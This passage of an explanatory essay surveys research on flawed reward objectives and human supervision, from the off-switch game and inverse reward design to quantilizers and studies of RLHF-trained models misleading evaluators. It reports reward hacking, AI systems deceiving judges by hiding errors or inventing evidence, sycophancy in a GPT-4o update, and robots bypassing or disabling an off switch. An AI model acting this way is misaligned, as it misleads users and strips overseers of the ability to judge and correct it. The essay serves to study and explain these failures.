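Learning a reward entirely from human comparisons discards any reward function the designers have already written. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep this written proxy and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, show a person its behaviour alongside that of a reference policy, ask which the person prefers, and refit the correction to all the answers so far.

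One test task is a small grid world in which an agent should water tomatoes. If the agent steps on the sprinkler square, all the tomatoes look watered, and the proxy rewards it as if they were. Suppose the proxy gives 10 for standing on the sprinkler and 6 for a proper round of watering, and a person prefers the watering. A correction could fix the ranking by raising the 6 or lowering the 10. The method favours lowering the 10, because it penalises any correction to the behaviour the person preferred. Where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the method penalises corrections to both behaviours.

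The preference for lowering rewards reflects an assumption that proxies overrate some steps and never underrate any. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this describes most known examples of reward hacking. Lowering rewards also helps in practice because the preferred behaviour often comes from the reference policy, which may be mediocre, and raising the reward for that behaviour would also credit any mistakes in it. The researchers saw this happen when they removed the penalties.

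The method doesn't depend on this assumption. The penalties fade over successive rounds, so the correction can eventually raise rewards too. In a simulation of giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, the proxy underrated good care because it put too much weight on the cost of treatment, but the method still did better than every alternative.

The other two tasks were setting pandemic lockdown rules and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway. Across all four, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, by the end of training, and it produced policies better than the reference policy. It usually needed far fewer comparisons, though on the motorway task learning from scratch did equally well early on. The judges were simulated and chose according to the true reward plus noise, so the experiments did not test how well the method works when human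 judges have blind spots. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T for a version of their method with an extra exploration step, assuming that total reward is a linear function of known features and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The version they tested leaves out that step, so the bound does not cover it. For the tested version, they prove only that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This proof assumes, among other things, that judges are perfectly consistent and compare behaviours by how far each falls short of optimal decisions. The simulated judges in the tests were noisy and compared total reward, so the theorem does not fully explain the good results.

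### When mistakes are cheap

With all these methods, the system may behave badly until people notice and correct it. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) describes when that is acceptable. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average over a long period matters. The period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

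Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, assuming good decisions afterwards, and let k be the number of decisions made before the system has trained on a given one. Over T decisions, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, to the order of ρk√T. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring constants, this allows a loss of 100,000 over a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the allowed average falls to 0.01. But if a single decision could lose a million, the bound would be too large to be useful.

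The argument compares the actual system with a well-aligned one, one decision at a time. The total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision, assuming good decisions follow it. Standard results show that continual training by small adjustments keeps this sum to order √T over T decisions when the training problem is convex, meaning roughly that every downhill path leads to the best solution. Neural network training is not convex, but Christiano expects it to behave similarly. He has no proof and says he would change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise.

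If Christiano is right, continual retraining solves the problem of distribution shift. The agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone would waste some time, and then new training data would correct it. But he assumes that the designers have a perfect objective to train on. He chose the low-stakes case because it separates the problem of finding a good objective from other problems. Retraining is therefore sufficient only if the supervisors' feedback already expresses the true objective.

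He also warns that low stakes do not rule out a disaster, because a situation could deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps, none of which people understand. The argument also depends on the systems remaining correctable, meaning that no AI system can corrupt the training process or seize resources faster than people can retrain it.

### Why a system might accept correction

A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way. A system that maximises a fixed objective may therefore have a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows that this reason can disappear if the robot is unsure of its objective.

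"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot aims to maximise value for that person but does not know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to U = +10 and a 40% chance to U = −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2. A perfect judge would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the judge errs at a rate e in both cases, deferring is worth

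0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

If the robot is 60% sure of a good outcome, deferring is better than acting as long as the judge errs less than 40% of the time. In general, if the robot assigns a probability p of at least ½ to the good outcome, deferring is better when the judge's error rate e is below 1 − p, the rate at which the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 95% sure of a good outcome therefore gains by bypassing a judge who errs 10% of the time.

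Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. If the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only when the person is fully rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

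They also analyse a person whose errors become rarer as more is at stake. The chance that this person allows the action is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable judge. This is the formula for comparisons again, with the action on one side and doing nothing on the other. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

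σ² × (average responsiveness of the person to U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot).

Responsiveness is how much the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. If permission does not depend on U, the first term is zero and deferring cannot help, because being switched off would give the robot no information about U.

Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between a robot that won't defer and one too inefficient to be useful.

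In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) connect the game to learning from comparisons. In their example, a person compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses the answers to form a probability distribution over what the person likes. They again find that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. As the comparisons accumulate, that uncertainty shrinks and the robot gains less from deferring, so successful supervision can weaken its reason to accept more supervision.

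This does no harm if the robot's confidence is justified. But suppose the evidence supports only a 60% chance that the action is good, while the robot assigns 95%, and the judge errs 10% of the time. The robot acts immediately, which has an expected value of 2, although deferring has an expected value of 5.

The standard training method doesn't produce this reason to defer. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the policy maximises the average of several reward models. It doesn't represent the possibility that this average is wrong, or that a person's intervention might be evidence of the error. The game also covers only one decision, with the person as the sole source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, the robot might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needed, and then deciding for itself.

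### The guarantee and its conditions

The bound from Shi and colleagues is the closest of these results to a guarantee for supervision by imperfect judges. With high probability, the total regret over K rounds with M sources is at most of order √(K/M) + ω, plus the cost of learning the environment. An ideal judge's preferences define the regret. The theorem requires that:

- people's choices depend on reward through a known formula, and the sources make their random errors independently;
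- the designers have a correct upper limit on ω;
- the reward model is able to represent the true reward, and the model of the environment is able to represent the true environment;
- the algorithm can solve the optimisation problems in each round, which may be impractical for large neural networks;
- the sources keep judging the behaviour that the system currently produces.

Relying on the bound in practice requires two more conditions. No single round must do serious harm, because the bound limits only the total across rounds. The system must also leave people able to correct it. The theorem assumes they can, and the off-switch game supports this only under its own assumptions.

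For nuanced goals, the limit on ω is the hardest condition to meet. In 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to satisfy its judges by appearing to grasp an object. Proposals such as debate between AI systems aim to help judges catch such errors. If every judge of a recommender overlooks the community's well-being, and this shifts their choices by five percentage points in each round, ω reaches 500 after 10,000 rounds, and hiring more judges with the same blind spot would not reduce it.

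## The case for planning against the worst meaning of the objective

Supervision can correct an error only after someone notices it. It fails if every judge shares a blind spot or if the first mistake destroys the system. Supporters of worst-case planning want the system to allow for errors in its objective before anyone finds them. They point out that designers write and check an objective with only particular situations in mind. When the system later encounters a new situation, the objective still produces a score, even though the designers never considered what that score should be.

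*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects the terrain to be dirt and grass, so her objective rewards getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to lava. Its terrain detector has never encountered lava and gives a meaningless reading, so the score for driving onto it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

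Yet the robot had enough information to avoid this. Alice wrote her objective for a place without lava, where an objective with a heavy penalty for lava would have worked equally well, so her leaving lava out is no evidence that she doesn't mind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the way people interpret speech. "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The listener considers what else the speaker could have said, and a robot can do the same with a written objective.

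### Treating the written objective as evidence

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead, in the training setting, to behaviour that is good by the true objective. The method has four steps.

1. Work out how the system would behave in the training setting if it followed the written proxy.
2. For each candidate true objective, calculate how likely a designer who held it would have been to write this proxy.
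3. Draw a sample of candidates, with the likelier ones appearing more often.
4. In the new setting, choose the plan whose lowest score across the sample is highest.

For the second step, let V(p, w) be the value, under true objective w, of the training behaviour that proxy p produces. The chance that a designer who wants w writes p is

e^(β·V(p, w)) ÷ (the sum of e^(β·V(p′, w)) over every proxy p′ they could have written).

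This has the same form as the formula for human comparisons, with proxies in place of clips. A larger β means a more skilful designer.

Suppose the training map offers a route of ten dirt cells and a shorter route of six cells, four of them grass. The designer can write "avoid grass", which leads to the long route, or "ignore grass", which leads to the short one. If the designer dislikes grass, so that each step scores −1 and each grass cell a further −2, the long route is worth −10 and the short one −14. With β = 1, this designer writes "avoid grass" with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−4), or 98%. For a designer who doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −10 and −6, and the probability is 2%. If a system starts by treating the two kinds of designer as equally likely, the instruction "avoid grass" raises its probability that the designer dislikes grass to 98%.

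Now suppose the system also assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth −5 or +5. The training map has no lava, so both values predict the same proxy, and reading the proxy leaves the odds at 50–50. The system has learned how the designer values grass but remains uncertain about lava.

In the new setting, a straight route takes five steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes eight steps on dirt. Lava is worth zero on average, so the straight route scores −5 on average and the detour −8, and a system that maximises the average score goes straight. In the worst case, the straight route scores −10 and the detour still scores −8, so a worst-case planner takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average over several objectives is the same as planning with one average objective, which discards everything the system has learned about its own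 uncertainty.

The sum in the formula is impractical to calculate because each possible proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other treats the behaviour the proxy produces in training as demonstrations by the designer, and applies an existing method for inferring an objective from demonstrations. A larger β corresponds to more demonstrations.

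### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The true objective was to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The researchers compared robots that used inverse reward design with a robot that maximised the proxy, and measured the share of runs in which each entered lava.

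The experiment had four versions. In the simplest, the robot could recognise lava, but the proxy's weight for it was meaningless because the training map contained none. Another version imitated reward hacking. Two sensors each reported the terrain and always agreed during training, but in the test, the first reported lava as grass and the second reported it as the target. A robot that relied on the second sensor would head for the lava. A proxy based on the first would have worked just as well in training, so inverse reward design allowed for either sensor being the right one, and the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

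The two harder versions gave the robot no lava detector. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on its terrain, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. In one version, the researchers took 1,000 samples of the three known terrains and fitted a formula to predict a cell's score from its 50 numbers, with +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy scored the label.

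With inverse reward design, the robot reliably avoided lava in the two simple versions, and did almost as well when the proxy scored the 50 numbers directly. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target, and the inference had to work from the classifier's labels.

The robot could plan against the single worst objective for a whole route, or against the worst objective at each step separately. Using the worst objective at each step was substantially more reliable, because a limited sample of candidate objectives may include one that penalizes lava and another that penalizes some other unfamiliar terrain, but none that penalizes both.

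Lavaland shows that the method can handle an omission in the objective without anyone pointing it out. The evidence is limited to small maps and simulated designers. Everything unfamiliar on those maps was bad, but the robot would also have avoided something unfamiliar and good, such as gold.

### Worst result and worst regret

So far, "worst" has meant the lowest score. It can also mean the largest regret, which is how far a choice's score falls short of the best choice's score under the same objective. As an example with invented scores, suppose an assistant must answer a question without knowing whether the user mainly wants detail or caution.

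| Reply | Score if the user wants detail | Score if the user wants caution | Worst result | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Detailed, with a warning | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Detailed | 10 | −4 | −4 | 5 |

The vague reply has the highest worst-case score, but if the user wants detail, it scores 9 less than the detailed reply. The detailed reply with a warning never scores more than 3 below the best choice, so it has the smallest worst-case regret.

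The ranking by worst result also depends on each objective's zero point, which is usually arbitrary. If we add 10 to every score in the caution column, that user's preferences and the regrets stay the same, but the worst results become 1, 7 and 6, and the detailed reply with a warning now ranks first.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem in Lavaland and tried three solutions. The first gave every candidate objective the same value at the robot's starting point, the second gave them all the same value for the average behaviour seen in training, and the third compared each route with the other available routes. The second worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

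However, a reply with small regret can still have a bad result. If the reply that includes a warning were unavailable, the vague reply would still have a worst regret of 9 and the detailed reply 5. Minimising the worst regret would then select the detailed reply, which might score −4. Someone who mainly wants to prevent harm has reason to compare replies by their worst result instead, provided the scores share a meaningful zero.

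### Regret with a learned reward model

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies worst-case regret to language models. Users want different things, so the true objective is their average preference, which the reward model's scores only estimate. Distributionally robust optimisation means planning for the worst of all the probability distributions close to an estimated one. Here, the uncertainty set reduces to every list of true average scores whose differences from the learned scores add up to at most δ.

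Let r̂ᵢ be the learned score of reply i and πᵢ the probability that the model gives that reply. Wang and colleagues prove that the worst regret is

δ + (the largest value of r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − (the average learned score under π).

In the worst case, the whole error δ falls on one reply that should have scored higher. The error matters most when that reply has a high learned score and a low probability of being chosen.

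Suppose three replies have learned scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and δ = 1. Always giving the top reply has a worst regret of 0.5, because the second reply might really be worth 2.5. The best policy gives the top reply 75% of the time and the second 25%, which lowers the worst regret to 0.375. It never gives the third reply, because even an error of 1 in its favour would leave it behind the others. With δ = 4, the probabilities become about 54%, 42% and 4%, and as δ grows they approach one third each.

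Maximising the worst result over the same uncertainty set gives a different answer. The worst error lowers the score of whichever reply the model gives most often, so with δ = 1 the best policy splits its choices evenly between the top two replies, even though one scored higher. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why planning for the worst result can be too pessimistic.

A real language model has too many possible replies to list, so the practical algorithm samples a group of replies to each prompt and adds a bonus to each reply's score before the usual training step. The bonus approximates the worst-case error, so it favours replies with a high score and a low probability. The algorithm also increases δ as the model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model then scores less familiar text.

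In a test scored by a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for real preferences, the new method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms. Planning for the worst result peaked at 0.79. These are the highest scores during training, so getting them in practice requires knowing when to stop. The exact theorem assumes a policy that can set the probabilities for each prompt freely, so it does not cover the trained language model, which has to approximate this with one shared set of parameters and a small sample of replies.

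### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Another way to limit the damage from a wrong objective is to rely on behaviour that people already tolerate. *Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes a system that considers actions an ordinary, tolerable policy might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the best fraction q, rather than picking the highest-scoring action.

Suppose a recommender draws 1,000 feeds of the kind human editors publish, ranks them by predicted revenue, and picks one at random from the top 100, so q is 0.1. No feed becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the editors. If one in 100,000 of the editors' feeds does serious harm, the recommender's rate is at most one in 10,000. In general, for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour.

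This is a great advantage for nuanced goals, because nobody has to specify the harm. The bound covers the community's well-being even if no designer has thought of it. But a smaller q gives more optimisation and a weaker bound. A system that picks the best feed in a million has q = 0.000001, so the bound allows up to a million times the ordinary harm.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same general idea to an agent that learns as it acts. The agent keeps many models of the world, each predicting both events and rewards, and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, then maximises the lowest reward any of them predicts. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% and the level is 90%, the agent plans for the worst case among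 the first three. Raising the level to 99% adds the fourth and makes the agent more cautious.

An agent this pessimistic might never try anything, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least about as well as the mentor and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never itself cause a kind of event that has not happened before. The agent's models must include some in which the new event turns out very badly, but the designers do not need to list the events that worry them. The agent is a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power, so these results show that such caution is consistent with learning but do not provide a system anyone could build.

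### A bound for correlated proxies

The quantilizer's bound assumes nothing about the quality of the proxy. A sharper result is possible if the proxy is a fairly good guide in ordinary circumstances. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) assume that the proxy and the true objective have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy, but allow the two to differ by any amount away from that policy's usual behaviour. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy produces a policy worse than the reference policy by the true objective.

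Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take every objective with this correlation as the uncertainty set and optimise against the worst of them. They prove that the new policy's improvement over the reference policy, by the true objective, is at least

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

The result is in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy. The other quantities are as follows.

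- P is how far the new policy's average proxy reward lies above that of the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the reference policy.
- χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. For each combination of situation and action, square the new policy's share of time and divide by the reference policy's share. Add these up and subtract 1.

If the reference policy divides its time equally among ten activities and the new policy splits its time equally among five of them, χ² is 5 × (0.2² ÷ 0.1) − 1 = 1. If the new policy does only one of the ten, χ² is 9. If it instead spends 10% of its time on something the reference policy does 0.01% of the time, that alone adds about 100 (0.1² ÷ 0.0001).

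The bound comes from splitting the true reward into two parts. When both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, the true reward equals r times the proxy reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes exactly r·P to the improvement. The remainder is unknown, so the bound assumes that it is lowest where the new policy has most increased the time it spends. The total change in behaviour has size √χ², and the part in the direction of the proxy has size P. By Pythagoras's theorem, that leaves a change of size √(χ² − P²) that can affect the remainder's contribution.

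With r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy with P = 1 and χ² = 1.25 is guaranteed an improvement of at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A policy with P = 2 and χ² = 20 gains twice as much on the proxy, but the lower bound on its improvement is 1.6 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8. It may still be better than the reference policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The same formula applies to a quantilizer that makes a single decision. Choosing from the top fraction q gives χ² = 1/q − 1. If proxy rewards under ordinary behaviour are normally distributed and r is 0.8, choosing from the top half guarantees an improvement of about 0.28. The bound falls to −0.06 for the top tenth and −3.6 for the top hundredth. Mild optimisation of a good proxy is therefore provably beneficial here, but the guarantee disappears under stronger optimisation of the same proxy.

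### What happened in five test environments

Laidlaw and colleagues had already built ORPO, a training method that subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward. Liu and colleagues' method, Max-Min, instead maximises their own bound, so its penalty leaves out the part of the change that runs in the direction of the proxy.

Their tests used five environments, each with a flawed proxy:

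- in traffic, the proxy rewarded speed where the true objective counted commuting time;
- in pandemic policy, it left out political cost;
- in insulin treatment, it measured the expected cost to the patient and ignored the health risk;
- in tomato watering, it overrated the sprinkler, as in the task that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used;
- in language-model training, it was a reward model with 70 million parameters, while one with 8 billion stood in for the true objective.

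Training used only the proxy. The worst-case columns give the lowest average reward across all objectives with the assumed correlation, in standard deviations relative to the reference policy.

| Environment | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
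| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-Min scored higher than the reference policy on the true objective in all five environments. ORPO scored higher than Max-Min in three of them but lower than the reference policy in the pandemic task. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO because its setting was chosen using the true reward, which designers would not have in practice. Liu and colleagues chose the setting for Max-Min using the worst-case score.

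Max-Min also had the better worst-case score in every environment, often by a huge margin. Yet all five of its worst-case scores are negative, so the theorem does not guarantee any of the improvements in true reward, which are experimental findings. Keeping the reference policy would have scored exactly 0, so training failed to find the policy with the best worst-case score. Some scores are hugely negative because the uncertainty set puts no fixed limit on how bad a rare situation can be.

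Liu and colleagues got better worst-case results with a second version, Linear Max-Min, which narrows the set of possible rewards. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between vehicles, with no negative weights. The worst-case improvements were +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic task. When the researchers recalculated the worst case with the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacked, the improvements fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so a positive guarantee depended on having the right list of features.

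The linear version also shows designers which weights would do the most damage. In traffic, the worst-case weights for most of the policies were concentrated on the distance between vehicles, which suggests that designers should check that part of the proxy first.

Performance depended heavily on the choice of r. In the tomato task, Max-Min earned a true reward of 8.2 when trained with r = 0.4, but only 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.16 with r = 0.7, both far below the reference policy's 6.0. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value when the correlation is unknown, but they have no principled way to choose it.

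χ² was also hard to measure in practice. In most of the environments, the researchers trained a neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output to estimate how much more often the new policy did each thing. ORPO's original version trained this network too little, so some of its policies drifted into situations the reference policy never visited. Training the network properly reduced the drift but raised training time in the insulin task from about 7 hours to 37.

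### The exact guarantee

For a system with a proxy and a reference policy, the theorem of Liu and colleagues gives the clearest guarantee from worst-case planning. By the true objective, the new policy's average reward exceeds that of the reference policy by at least r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²) standard deviations, if these conditions hold:

- under the reference policy, the true reward has correlation r with the proxy (a higher correlation is also fine if P is positive);
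- the new policy never does anything, in any situation, that the reference policy would never do there;
- P and χ² are the true values for the new policy. If designers estimate them from samples, the error in the estimate carries over to the bound.

The guarantee concerns an average and is relative to the reference policy, so a policy that improves on a harmful reference policy may still be harmful. The bound guarantees a benefit only when its value is positive.

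The first condition is the hardest to check, because r depends on the true objective. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, calculating its correlation with the proxy, and using the lower end of the confidence interval as r. If 100 independent samples show a correlation of 0.8, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.72. In the example with P = 1 and χ² = 1.25, using 0.72 instead of 0.8 lowers the guaranteed improvement from 0.5 to about 0.37.

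For a nuanced goal, the true rewards in that sample would have to come from people's judgements. If the people who judge a recommender's feeds overlook the community's well-being, the calculation gives the proxy's correlation with their judgements, which may be much higher than its correlation with what the community wants.

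## Whether supervisors can judge what they are shown

All the guarantees for supervision depend on people's judgements staying close to the true objective. In an early failure from 2017, evaluators thought a simulated robot hand had grasped an object when it had only moved between the object and the camera. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

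DeepMind (2017), announcing the same work, wrote that a person could "spot and correct any undesired behaviours" while reviewing only about 0.1% of what the system did. This was true for the hand, because everyone involved knew what a grasp was and the researchers could work out what had gone wrong with the view. On harder tasks, such a trick may fool the people responsible for noticing it.

### Models trained for approval

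Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested whether ordinary training on a reward model teaches language models to mislead people when nobody intends it. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a competition problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more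 for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of this kind of answer and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest ones.

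| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares them on the same problems. After the model was trained with the specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

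Lack of effort does not explain the result. People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model on the true reward. Its correctness improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from flaws in the original reward rather than from the training method itself.

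The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It did little better than guessing on these models, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

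The experiment is two years old, and its models were small even then, with about 7 billion parameters. The time limits also matter, because an expert given a day would have caught many of these errors. But much of the feedback companies collect comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on it.

Shi and colleagues' regret bound requires an upper limit on ω, the judges' total deviation, and these results make that limit harder to set. Evaluators approved about 30% of the original model's wrong programs, but 48% of its wrong programs after training. The deviation depends on what the system has learned to show people, so a measurement made before training may be badly out of date afterwards.

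### Judges who see only part of what happened

Careful evaluators with plenty of time can still misjudge a system if they don't see all the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system that installs software while a person judges it from the log. If the system suppresses error messages, a failed installation leaves the log empty, and the person cannot tell whether the system tried and failed or never tried.

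Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, no attempt 0, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −6 because the user doesn't know about it. These values are invented. Half of all attempts succeed, and success always appears in the log. The table shows the average value of each policy, and how it looks to a person who thinks there is a 10% or a 90% chance that there was a failure when the log is empty.

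| Policy | True value | As judged, 10% suspicion | As judged, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Do not install | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

If the judge is trusting, training favours hiding the errors. In this case, honesty scores better only if the judge is at least two-thirds sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

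Too much suspicion causes a different failure. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful installation is silent by default. A judge who assumes that silence means the system never attempted the installation rewards it for printing a detailed log, even though the user would prefer not to see the log. They call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

They prove that when training on partial observations leads to the wrong policy, at least one of the two must occur. A policy's value as judged equals its true value, plus the average amount by which the judge overestimates it, minus the average amount by which the judge underestimates it. So if a policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, the judge must overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Overestimating it more is deceptive inflation, because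 the policy also looks better. Underestimating it less is overjustification, because the policy's true value is also lower.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a log that depends only on what happened, and people whose choices follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula, based on what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues call the last assumption optimistic and expect real judges to do at least as badly.

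Designers could try to correct for what the judge cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations, giving the learning system an exact description of the judge's beliefs. Standard training found the wrong policy in all four. The corrected version found the right one in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Even an exact description of the judge's beliefs can leave the goal undetermined. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the system was set to hide errors. The feedback therefore reveals only an average of the values of these two cases, and it is equally consistent with a person who wants errors hidden.

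In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more everyday case. A user asks for a table at a restaurant that is full. The system hacks the booking records and replaces another diner's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs-up, without learning that someone else lost their table. A viewer rating a recommended video is in much the same position, because they don't see how it affects the community's well-being.

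### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model went well beyond flattery, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

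OpenAI explained that several changes to training had combined badly. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and the chatbot's memory feature made the effect stronger. OpenAI's usual evaluations did not detect the problem, and it had no test for excessive agreeableness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it.

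In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is also a problem of partial observation, because a user who rates one reply can say whether it was pleasant but cannot see what months of such replies will do.

This causal explanation comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check it without the training runs. The episode is also partly a success for human supervision, because users complained and OpenAI acted within three days, as the low-stakes argument for continual correction would predict. But the fault was caught by members of the public after release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million. They noticed the flattery because it was crude, and a milder version could have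 pleased the same raters without provoking any complaints.

### Errors that leave no trace in the feedback

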